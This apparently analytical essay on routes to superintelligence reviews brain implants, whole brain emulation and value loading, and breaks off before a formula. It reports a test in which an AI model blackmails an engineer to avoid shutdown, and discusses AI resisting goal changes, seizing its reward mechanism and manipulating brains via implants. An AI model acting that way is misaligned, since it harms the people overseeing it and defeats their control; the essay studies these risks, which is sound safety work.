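*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second. This counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which keys a typist presses but not how hard. An expert typist produces ten characters a second, and each carries about one bit because English is so predictable.

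Slow fingers can't be the whole explanation, because people take in information at similar rates. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors study the cube before they start turning it. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to take in one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, which is 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. A champion at memorizing shuffled cards took in about 18 bits per second.

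"About 10" is a loose summary, since the paper's table lists 28–45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognizing objects. By Bostrom's figure for the retina, the eye still delivers 200,000 times as much as the highest of these rates. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve higher, at up to 100 million bits per second. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone could handle.

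The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the case for the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which matter most for superintelligence. But he and some other neuroscientists think it leaves too much out. He told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate.

Matt Angle, who heads Paradromics, a company that sells high-capacity implants, defends them in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Angle accepts that more sensory input is unlikely to speed up thought, but argues that an implant must still record in detail. A traffic camera needs a sharp image to read a license plate, even though the plate number takes only a few bytes to send. Measurements of a cruder device support this point. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between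 the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, an interface that needs no surgery achieved 0.32–0.47 bits per second, compared with 4.78–6.37 for a mouse. Angle also notes that people value rich experience for its own sake, which is a good reason to restore someone's sight but has little to do with intelligence.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, expects diminishing returns from adding electrodes. The early gains come from cleaner signals and fewer errors. After that, the limit is how quickly a person can decide what to do or say next. Jiang adds that all existing measurements come from people using natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist undetected.

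A more basic problem with using bit rates to rule out superintelligence is that they measure how fast people make choices, while intelligence depends mostly on how good the choices are. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so announcing one takes about five bits whether the player is a beginner or a world champion. An implant that improved the thinking behind each move could make someone far more capable at the same 10 bits per second. niplav suggests, for example, that a person might hold 11 items in working memory instead of 7.

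An implant that made people superintelligent would have to change how the brain computes, which is much harder than adding a data channel. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya compares extra channels to adding USB ports to a computer, which doesn't change its processor. The bandwidth figures therefore refute Musk's argument for implants, but they don't rule out every possible implant.

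### An implant that does the thinking

Bostrom argued that almost the whole brain helps to make sense of data, so removing the bottleneck would take a prosthesis for almost the whole brain. Such a prosthesis would be a general AI, which could run on a computer outside the body without any surgery.

This argument is strong against implants as a route to full superintelligence, but it doesn't address intermediate cases. An artificial memory could be very useful without being a general AI. But as the machine does more of the work, the person contributes less. niplav points out that once the AI surpasses human ability at most of a task, the human slows the joint system down, and an AI working alone can outcompete the pair.

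Any head start would also be short. If implants made people twice as good at supervising AI, niplav writes, a doubling in the AI's ability would cancel the gain. If AI ability grows even roughly as fast as METR's time horizons, the advantage might last months rather than decades. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post in favor of brain interfaces, reached a similar conclusion and thought the main benefit of the interfaces would be better early decisions about AI.

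The post estimated that people were about 15 years from upgrading their minds and about 6 from losing control of AI. Another commenter replied that even a device that already worked in chimpanzees would need about 15 years of adaptation and testing before people could use it. AI already drives much of the progress and might shorten the research. In 2016, researchers at the Swiss institute EPFL got a partly paralyzed monkey walking again by sending signals from its brain to a stimulator below the injury. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) credits this success to machine learning that decoded the signals in real time, rather than to better electrodes. If implants depend on AI in this way, they are unlikely to arrive far ahead of it.

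### Sending thoughts between brains

Sending an idea directly from one person to another through implants, as some people hope to do, would be harder than copying a file. Files copy well because both computers use the same format, but brains have no standard format, as *SRG 4* notes in its summary of Bostrom's case. The pattern of activity that means "dog" in one person's brain depends on that person's wiring and history, and could mean nothing in another's.

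A link between two brains would have to record the sender's pattern of brain activity, work out what it means, find the pattern with the same meaning in the receiver, and produce it by stimulating the right neurons. People already do something similar with language, after spending years learning to translate between their own patterns of brain activity and shared words.

Reading information out of the brain looks easier than it did in 2014. Tang and colleagues (2023) trained software on 16 hours of brain scans from each of several people listening to stories. The software could recover the gist of new stories from the person it had trained on, but did barely better than chance on anyone else. By 2025 Tang and Huth could adapt it to a new person with about an hour of scans, even if that person had only watched silent films in the scanner. People's private codes evidently have enough in common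 for software to translate roughly between them.

Writing information into the brain is far behind reading it out. In a 2019 University of Washington experiment, two people watching a Tetris-like game told a third whether to rotate a block. A magnetic pulse made the receiver see a flash for "yes", and groups chose correctly 81% of the time. This was a real brain-to-brain link, but each message carried only one bit, in a code everyone had agreed on beforehand.

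Skills may be even harder to transfer. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might help people learn faster, but they would still have to practice.

### The best case for implants

The most serious reply to Bostrom is that brains change with use. A permanent link, available from an early stage of thought, might become part of how a person thinks in a way that a screen never could. In *Reinventing Ourselves*, the philosopher Andy Clark contrasts this view, in which the interface literally extends the thinker, with the more conservative view of an ordinary thinker using a new device. Cochlear implants offer some support for the reply. They replace thousands of sensory cells with a couple of dozen electrodes, yet many deaf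 people learn to understand speech through them.

Animal experiments show that brains can adapt to an implant, but slowly when it requires new patterns of neural activity. Ganguly and Carmena (2009) gave monkeys a fixed rule for turning the activity of certain neurons into cursor movements. Over several days the monkeys learned a stable way of using it, which they could recall immediately the next day. Sadtler and colleagues (2014) found that monkeys could learn a new rule within hours if it used combinations of activity that their neurons already produced, but struggled with rules that needed unfamiliar combinations. Oby and colleagues (2019) later found that monkeys could develop new combinations after days of practice. All these monkeys were learning to move a cursor, which is much easier than learning a better way to reason.

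A fair test would compare two groups of volunteers who had practiced for the same number of months with the same AI, one through an implant and the other through a screen and microphone. The reply would gain strong support if the implant group became clearly better at unfamiliar problems and if its advantage grew with the capacity of the link. Finding someone who could produce messages faster than speech, and confirm afterwards that the messages matched what they had meant, would also help, as evidence for the faster inner stream Jiang leaves open. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on human enhancement, similarly says in IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* that an implant that supplies information has to be a lot better than a phone or screen to be worth having. Patients who already have implants could take part in early versions of the test, so nobody would need to operate on healthy people first.

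### Who controls the link

Even a modest implant raises problems that a phone does not. *Superintelligence Superintimate* warns that without care "we could forfeit sovereignty over the mind". An implant that reads brain activity can pick up words a person considered and rejected, or an emotion they would rather hide. Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy, and could sometimes detect numbers that people were counting silently. They also built a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user thought of a password, which the system recognized more than 98% of the time. Jiang argues that a decoded signal should count as communication only after the user selects and confirms it. This protects the user but loses some of the speed the implant was meant to provide.

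Stimulation is more dangerous, because it can change what a person does or wants. Some Parkinson's patients have become impulsive or manic after deep brain stimulation, and an untrustworthy AI might cause such changes deliberately. niplav argues that humans have long practice at resisting manipulation through speech but none at resisting direct manipulation of their neurons, so even a narrow channel into the brain could be enough for a takeover. Read-only implants avoid this danger, but most of the hoped-for enhancements, including better memory and a seamless link to AI, also require writing to the brain.

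Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, asks whether decisions made through an implant would remain the user's own. In this model, genuine consent has to happen in the brain, and the brain can examine only a limited amount of what the machine sends it, so a more powerful machine doesn't let the user consent to more. Kitamura concludes that implants alone can't keep people competitive with AI, and proposes adding lab-grown brain tissue. The model isn't backed by data, and its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. But the underlying worry is reasonable, because a person who approves suggestions too complicated to check has handed the decision to the machine.

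Users also depend on the company that made the device. Zheng and Meister note that the main makers of retinal implants went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned of seizures and came to feel that it was part of her. When the maker ran out of money, she had to have it removed against her wishes. The loss would be worse for someone whose memory or reasoning relied on an implant. Even a company that stayed in business could raise its prices or change the software. Before such implants go on sale, regulators could require makers to set aside money for long-term support and to let other firms maintain the devices.

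A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* suggests that American and Chinese leaders could use brain interfaces to verify that each was telling the truth about an AI treaty. Today's methods are far too unreliable for this. Ganis and colleagues (2011) used brain scans to detect lies with 100% accuracy when people cooperated, but accuracy fell to 33% when people made small, hidden movements to confuse the test. Each government would also have to trust the other's equipment while protecting its own leader's secrets, and a sincere leader could still change their mind or lose office. Inspecting data centers would reveal more about whether a country was keeping its promise.

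## Judging whole brain emulation and what it might set off

An implant leaves a person's biological brain in place, with all its limits. Whole brain emulation would replace the brain with software that works the same way. The emulation could combine a human's values with a program's advantages, since its operators could copy it, pause it and perhaps speed it up. But nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm, and the research might produce a less safe kind of AI first.

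### From brain to program

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to this part of Bostrom's book, divides whole brain emulation into scanning a brain, translating the scans into a model, and simulating the model on a computer.

Scanning a brain in the necessary detail destroys it, because technicians have to cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick for an electron microscope. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, they embed the tissue in a gel that swells until individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, are visible under a light microscope. It can also show which proteins a synapse contains, which gives some indication of how the synapse behaves.

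For the translation, people correct the wiring that software has traced, and researchers give every neuron and synapse equations for how it responds to signals. To run the simulation, a computer updates these equations thousands of times a second, taking input from a real or virtual body and sending commands back to it.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a roadmap for this work in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Their central hypothesis was that a complete list of the brain's parts, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough to emulate it, even if nobody understood how the brain as a whole produces thought.

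They also distinguished an emulation, which has to produce the right outward behavior through the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to produce the behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer would remember the event or report that it didn't.

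### Three grades of copy

Bostrom thought early emulations might be imperfect copies, and distinguished three possible results. A high-fidelity emulation has the knowledge, skills and values of the original person. A distorted emulation can do most of the same intellectual work, but some of its dispositions are not human. A generic emulation, like an infant, lacks an adult's memories and skills but can learn most of what a person can learn.

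Only a high-fidelity emulation would clearly inherit the person's values. A generic emulation would get many of its values from whoever raised it, if the copying preserved whatever makes children responsive to upbringing. A distorted emulation is the most worrying for control because it could pass every test of competence and still lack the original person's compassion or restraint.

There is some reason to expect that the first emulations will be distorted. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, warns that uploading could produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". It distinguishes the fast signals between neurons from the slower changes by which a brain learns. The fast signaling seems robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The slow changes are easier to disturb. Common antidepressants alter emotional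 processing, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore sound like the original person for a few minutes and then gradually become someone else.

Readers of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an article on a 2026 demonstration, disagreed about how much error a copied brain could tolerate. One pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers, and expected brains to be at least as tolerant. Another replied that such errors are mostly independent, so they tend to cancel out, while a missing chemical pathway would push the whole brain in one direction. A dose of LSD puts only about ten molecules in the brain for each synapse, yet it transforms a person's state of mind. The first reader answered that LSD also affects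 small groups of neurons in a dish, so a cheap laboratory test would catch an error like that. This is a good answer for faults that show up in a few cells, but it helps less with a slow loss of empathy, which nobody can measure in a dish.

### What researchers have mapped and modeled

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synaptic resolution | What the most advanced models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
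| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system | Crawling and simple responses to the senses, without learning |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 in the brain | Whole brain, and the nerve cord | Which neurons respond during feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, mostly unchecked | Activity in 86 billion simplified neurons, copied from no one |

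Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons by hand through printed images. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses. Four decades later, the best models still reproduce only a small part of what the worm does. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, crawls in a realistic zigzag and responds to simple sensory cues. Real worms can also learn to avoid a smell they associate with harm, but BAAIWorm cannot learn because the strengths of its synapses never change.

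Progress has been slow partly because the diagram leaves out much of the signaling. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

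Work on the fly is more encouraging. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed a connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues turned it into a model the same year. They treated every neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, ignoring its shape and most of its chemistry. The model still predicted which neurons would respond to tastes and touches, and identified pathways that control feeding and grooming. Wiring alone evidently contains a lot of information about function, though the model is far from reproducing everything a fly does.

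Mammals are much further off. The MICrONS project (2025) mapped a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex containing 523 million synapses and about 120,000 neurons, almost as many neurons as in a whole fly brain. People have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. In a human sample of the same size, they had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons. A whole human brain has about 1.2 million times the volume of either sample.

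### The fly that Eon "uploaded"

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a virtual fly walking toward food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the virtual fly worked. The team connected the brain model by Shiu, who now leads Eon's engineering, to an existing virtual body. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Existing controllers that produce fly-like walking then move the legs, and the cycle repeats. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The model has almost no learning, hunger or hormones, and the visual system activity shown in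 the video has little effect on what the fly does.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a three-line script telling the fly to groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk could have produced much the same video. Eon's model omits the nerve cord's neurons, about 15,000 of which a real fly uses to turn commands into movement. That omission now looks more serious because a June 2026 map of the fly's entire nervous system suggests that local circuits throughout the body share control of behavior, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

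Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed experimentally that a walking virtual fly proves little. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked. Another neuroscientist suggested randomly connected neurons as a control. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy", The Transmitter reports in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A convincing demonstration would have to show that the fly's own wiring works better than a worm's or a random network, and that the model responds correctly to new situations.

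### Progress since the 2008 roadmap

Scanning has improved greatly since Sandberg and Bostrom wrote. Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. Most of the saving came from faster microscopes and from AI that traces the neurons.

Even $100 per neuron is too much for large brains, since it implies $7 billion for a mouse and $8.6 trillion for a human. For the mouse, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $7–21 billion for human proofreading, plus $200–300 million for imaging. In the human sample, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, so AI would have to do nearly all the checking. The newest software makes far fewer errors, which brings the cost of proofreading down to about the cost of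 imaging. Imaging a human brain would cost around $100 billion with today's electron microscopes, or about $4 billion with expansion microscopy and faster optics, according to the 2026 memo. These figures are rough, and the $4 billion estimate relies on two expansion techniques that nobody has combined.

Recording the activity of living neurons has also improved, but it is harder to scale up. Researchers can now follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, compared with a few thousand in 2008. They have not recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal simultaneously. They may never do so in a mammal, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, then applying those rules to the wiring of large ones. This requires wiring and activity data from the same animal,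 and such data are very rare. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announces an early dataset of this kind for a young zebrafish.

The 2008 roadmap asked designers of speculative technologies to state their untested assumptions and propose experiments to check them. The worm is the obvious test of the roadmap's own assumption that a parts list and local rules are enough to emulate a brain. The results so far don't refute that assumption, because the worm's parts list still lacks much of the chemistry, but they do show that a wiring diagram is only part of the list.

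According to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers might capture brains of under a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away, close to Bostrom's 2014 guess of very roughly mid-century. AI may well automate most research long before then. The memo estimates that even with that help, a human emulation would take at least six months and probably over a year, because laboratories would still have to grow neurons, prepare tissue and test the method on mice.

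### The neuromorphic detour

Bostrom's main worry about promoting emulation was technology coupling, meaning that the work might produce neuromorphic AI first. An emulation needs every relevant detail of a brain, but an engineer who discovered a few of the cortex's principles could build a capable AI sooner, using ordinary software to fill the gaps. That AI would be hard to understand and would lack human motives, so Bostrom ranked it as less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from first principles.

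The danger depends on how much neuroscience an emulation requires. *Superintelligence 18*, another of the reading group's guides, asks whether the first emulation will copy low-level functions without much understanding, as the 2008 roadmap proposed, or will rely heavily on advanced cognitive neuroscience. If copying is enough, AI designers have little to borrow until the emulation is nearly finished, but if emulation takes deep understanding, they could use each discovery as soon as it is published. The work with worms points toward the need for deep understanding. Researchers still need to learn how synapses change with experience, which AI designers would also want to know. The 2008 roadmap even listed neuromorphic spin-offs for AI among the benefits of the research.

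However, the effect may be very small. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring forward human-level AI by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. The exact figure is a guess, but developers built today's leading models without a map of a brain. Neuromorphic AI is now unlikely to arrive first as a separate technology. The remaining worry is that a discovery about the brain, such as how people learn so much from so few examples, could make existing AI more powerful without making it easier to understand.

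### Eth's case for neural probes

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts Bostrom's ranking of neuromorphic AI but is more favorable to emulation. Eth plots an AI's expected safety against its similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. An AI built from scratch has an intermediate level of safety. Safety falls as the design borrows more from the brain, because the design becomes messier and harder to align with any chosen values. Near an exact copy, safety rises above that of an AI built from scratch, because a copy already has human values.

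Eth gives several reasons for placing emulations so high. Brains tolerate small faults, psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies, and seven billion people with human-level intelligence had never managed to take over the world. An emulation would also find it harder than a purpose-built AI to improve itself quickly, because the brain's design is so tangled, and this would give people more time to stop it if something went wrong. Eth grants that more powerful AI would probably follow, but thinks emulations of wise and capable people could help make it safe.

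Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. Brains tolerate scattered damage much better than a chemical change that affects every synapse, and an emulation is likely to contain the second kind of error. The comparison with seven billion people also leaves out copying. A million copies of one person would share goals and know each other's minds, so they could cooperate much more closely than a million strangers.

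If the curve has this shape, the worst outcome is to get most of the way to an emulation and stop. Eth therefore looks for a technology that helps emulation more than it helps neuromorphic AI, and proposes nanoscale neural probes. These devices, not yet invented, would record electrical and chemical signals across whole circuits in a living brain, in detail finer than a single cell. Much of the brain's information processing happens at that scale, within the branches of neurons and at synapses, and involves about 200 less common signaling chemicals besides the ten or so main ones. Electron microscopes show the structure of dead tissue but not its activity, MRI is too coarse, and the finest electrodes follow only a few cells. The probes would favor emulation because it would need all this detail, which a neuromorphic design could do without.

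Sandberg and Bostrom thought that automated slicing and imaging, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, could provide enough detail without nanotechnology. Later evidence of signals that bypass the worm's synapses supports Eth's warning that wiring is not enough, but expansion microscopy can now recover some of the missing chemistry from dead tissue. The memo estimates that a million experiments on neurons grown in dishes would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million experiments would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many experiments an emulation would need, and Eth doubts that neurons in a dish behave as they do in a brain.

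Probes would also help neuromorphic AI to overtake AI built from scratch, which would be less safe. Eth replies that the two brain-based technologies would probably arrive close together, so a small push is more likely to change which of them comes first than to move either ahead of AI built from scratch. For example, probes might bring neuromorphic AI forward from 2060 to 2055 and emulation from 2063 to 2053. If AI built from scratch were due in 2080, emulation would then arrive first instead of neuromorphic AI. If it were due in 2030, it would come first with or without the probes. The second case looks much more like the world of 2026, so the safety case for funding probes is weaker now than it was in 2017.

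### Controlling a program that may be a person

An emulation's operators could control it in ways that are impossible with an enhanced human. They could save its state before a risky decision, test copies in thousands of staged situations, restore the earlier version if something went wrong, and pause it while they thought.

How closely people could supervise an emulation depends on its speed. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might typically think 1,000 times faster than people. At that speed, an emulation would live through a year in under nine hours. According to the 2026 memo, current hardware would allow only about five times human speed, and each emulation would occupy some 20,000 top-end AI chips at a cost of around $40,000 an hour. An emulation running today would therefore be much easier to supervise than one running on cheaper, faster future computers.

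Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, similarly argued that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The trend since then has been unfavorable, because the main obstacle is now missing biological data, and computing power keeps growing while researchers collect it. The paper also suggested, less confidently, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because there would be more emulations at the start. A larger first group would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

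Eckersley and Sandberg put particular weight on computer security. If thieves can easily take over other people's processors, emulation could upset the balance of power between countries, since whoever had the best hackers could run the most minds. Publishing the methods and code makes emulation safer if owners can protect their machines, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favored openness. The security of the emulations themselves matters just as much, because someone who stole a copy could make it work or suffer without anyone else knowing.

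Operators might also change what an emulation wants. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, calls this "emulation modulation" and compares it to giving the emulation digital psychoactive drugs. An operator might adjust the simulated effect of a brain chemical across every synapse, or in one region only, and see whether a copy became calmer or more cooperative. This would be more precise than a real drug and easy to reverse. But today's drugs have only a limited effect on people's motives, and no known chemical makes someone reliably honest. Bostrom left open whether modulation could be accurate enough to keep an emulation safe as it became superintelligent. Each adjustment also makes the emulation a less faithful copy of the person whose values were the reason to trust it.

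Copying can change the values of a population of emulations even if nobody edits a mind. In the economy Hanson describes, employers make the most copies of the most profitable emulations. Eth notes that this could favor patient, careful and law-abiding workers, which would be good for safety. But it could also outweigh any effort to upload the most ethical people, leaving the population's values to depend on what employers pay for.

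All of these controls raise the question of whether the emulation is a person. *Can software suffer?* (2014) describes the work of Sandberg, who asks whether emulations could suffer, whether deleting one would be killing, and what status its copies would have. Sandberg advises assuming that an emulation may have whatever mental properties the original had, and treating it accordingly. On that view, putting a copy through a thousand frightening tests would be a thousand cruel experiments, and modulating it without consent would be forced drugging. The conflict between control and rights is sharpest for high-fidelity emulations, because their closeness to a human being makes their values trustworthy and also gives them the strongest claim to rights.

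Consent could ease the problem. Before the scan, a volunteer could agree to certain tests, pauses and limits on copying, much as astronauts accept restrictions on a mission. But the scan would end the volunteer's biological life, and the emulation might later change its mind. Its operators would then have to either let it withdraw, which would mean losing some of their control over it, or hold someone prisoner.

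## Getting values into an AI built from scratch

A brain emulation starts out with somebody's values, even if the copying distorts them. An AI built from scratch isn't copied from anyone, so its values depend on what its makers put in and what its training happens to produce. Bostrom argued in 2014 that the makers could not count on those values being humane. Language models have since weakened part of his argument because they learn a great deal about human values from text, though a system can know what people value without acting on that knowledge.

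### Why intelligence doesn't guarantee good values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is pursued for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Intelligence here is skill at finding ways to achieve goals, so a superintelligence could in principle devote itself to curing diseases or to counting grains of sand. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline of the book's reasoning, describes cognitive abilities as largely independent of final goals. The thesis does not address which goals are likely in practice.

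In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) contrasts two views of how rationality relates to values. David Hume thought a perfectly rational being could have any values, while Immanuel Kant thought a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, superintelligent machines would also be exceptionally good. But their makers would have less control over them, because a smarter system might judge the values it was given to be irrational and reject them. Chalmers leans toward Hume. Even someone who sides with Kant should be cautious about expecting moral machines, because Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could be brilliant at engineering without it.

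Bostrom's other main idea is instrumental convergence, which means that the same means are useful for many different final goals. A capable system will therefore probably try to survive, even without a survival instinct, and to keep its current goals, improve its abilities and acquire resources. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a fictional test in which an AI model had the goal of serving American interests and learned that an engineer was about to shut it down. The model reasoned that it couldn't serve those interests once it was shut down, and decided to blackmail the engineer over an affair.

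Bostrom's best-known examples show how these two ideas combine. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes how a superintelligence told to maximize happiness in the world might conclude that the most efficient plan is to destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts. The instruction doesn't specify whose happiness counts, and a simulated happy thought could take far less energy than a human life, so replacing people with simulations would raise the total. People would try to stop the plan, so the system has a reason to disable them first. It could know that its programmers would be horrified and still proceed, because its goal is to maximize happiness rather than to do what they meant.

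This example assumes a system that pursues one goal without limit and is powerful enough to achieve it. A system with several modest goals, or with equally powerful rivals, would probably do less damage. But Chalmers points out that a powerful system doesn't need a strange goal to be dangerous. If it valued scientific progress and were neutral about human beings, we couldn't expect people to survive in the long run.

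### Four ways to choose a system's motives

Bostrom's four methods of motivation selection differ in how much the designers have to work out for themselves.

In direct specification, programmers write down the AI's rules or goals. The most famous example is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, shows how a superintelligence might apply this law literally. People come to harm all the time, so the safest course might be to put everyone into an artificial coma. The programmers could redefine "harm" to rule out comas, but other gaps would remain, just as legislators never foresee every case their laws will cover. Moral theories have the same problem. A rule to save as many lives as possible would allow a surgeon to kill one patient and give the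 organs to five others. Most people recoil from that because of intuitions that a program may lack.

*Superintelligence 14*, the reading group's guide to these methods, asks whether such examples prove much. They show that a few people fail to write a watertight specification in a short time, but a thousand researchers working for a decade might do better. The answer depends on whether a nearly correct description of human values would be nearly as good as a perfect one or as useless as a phone number with one wrong digit, and nobody has settled that.

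Domesticity means giving the system narrow ambitions, so that its designers need to specify good behavior only for a small range of situations. Bostrom's main example is an oracle, which only answers questions. Domesticity would combine well with physical confinement, since a system is easier to hold if its goals give it no reason to leave. But even a modest goal can have large consequences. An oracle whose goal is to answer correctly could always become a little more certain by getting more computers. A participant in the reading group similarly argued that an AI told to make exactly ten paperclips might go on building machinery to check its count. Domesticity also requires somebody to specify what counts as a small effect on the world, so that the system's idea of one matches ours.

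With indirect normativity, the designers give the system a procedure for working out what it should value. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had grown further together. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues for delegating this work because our present understanding of what is good is probably full of errors, and a superintelligence may be able to see past them. But a small mistake in the procedure could be disastrous if nobody can stop the system afterwards.

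Participants in the *Superintelligence 14* discussion raised two further problems with this method. The first was that clearer thinking might never reconcile people who want as many children as they can afford with people who want to preserve wilderness. The second was that an AI whose final goal was the procedure itself might carry it out even if doing so meant simulating people who suffered. It would be safer to give the AI the goal of satisfying whatever values the procedure would produce, and let it find out what they are by any decent means.

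Augmentation increases the intelligence of a person, a group of people or a brain emulation whose motives are already acceptable, so nobody has to define goodness.

Augmentation is unavailable for an AI built from scratch, because there is no earlier mind whose motives it could keep. Danaher calls this a possible "forced choice", because the route to superintelligence may decide whether augmentation is the only method or not an option at all. One reader of *Superintelligence 14* disagreed, suggesting that an engineered AI tested for years could be a better starting point than a human brain, because its makers could trace where its values came from. That might work for later generations of AI, but the original would first need to get good values by another method. AI companies already do something similar when they use existing models to write training material for new ones. Any flaw in an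 older model's judgment can pass to its successors this way.

### Techniques for loading values

Once designers have chosen the values, they still have to get them into the machine. Bostrom calls this the value-loading problem. Chalmers notes that it is simplest for an AI that maximizes a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. Its makers can write the values into the formula, if they know how to express them. If an AI comes from learning or evolution, its makers control only its starting state, its learning rule and the experiences they give it.

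Artificial evolution would create many variants of a program and keep those that behave well. But the survivors might pass the test without having the values it was meant to detect. Chalmers adds that systems evolved to maximize their own reproduction are unlikely to defer to another species. Bostrom also considered imitating how children acquire values through experience. That would require copying inherited brain mechanisms that nobody understands well, and a slightly different version of them might produce quite different values from the same upbringing.

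"Motivational scaffolding" would give a young AI simple temporary goals, then replace them once it could understand better ones. But the AI would treat the temporary goals as its final goals, so it might resist having them replaced, as Bostrom explains in *Superintelligence*. In an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that an early AI with reasonable human values would want to keep them as it grew, partly because humans want AIs to keep them. Resistance to change would therefore protect good values as firmly as bad ones, so it is important to get the values right before the AI can resist changes to them.

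#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to higher rewards become more likely. Bostrom's example is a program that learned backgammon by gradually improving its estimates of how good each board position was. The same process can teach a system that helping people brings higher rewards.

Bostrom objected that the system would value helping people only as a means to reward. Once it was capable enough, the surest way to get the maximum reward would be to seize control of the mechanism that delivers it. Researchers call this wireheading. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, also warned of it, but thought that such an agent might never become superintelligent because it has no model of itself and so couldn't protect or improve its own hardware.

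Training a system with rewards may not make it want reward, although the objection assumes it does. The reward determines which tendencies the training strengthens, and different tendencies can earn the same reward. A model that gets high marks for honest answers might care about honesty, about pleasing whoever is grading it, or about the marks themselves. These motives would all produce the same behavior during training and lead to different behavior only later, when honesty and good marks conflicted. This makes wireheading less certain than Bostrom suggested, but it also makes it harder for developers to know what the model cares about.

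#### Value learning

Bostrom had more hope for value learning, in which an AI's goal is to satisfy values that it doesn't yet know. He compared this to a description of what is valuable, sealed in an envelope that the AI can't open. The AI would treat the contents as a question about the world, form hypotheses and look for evidence. In simplified form, it would choose the action with the highest score on this formula:

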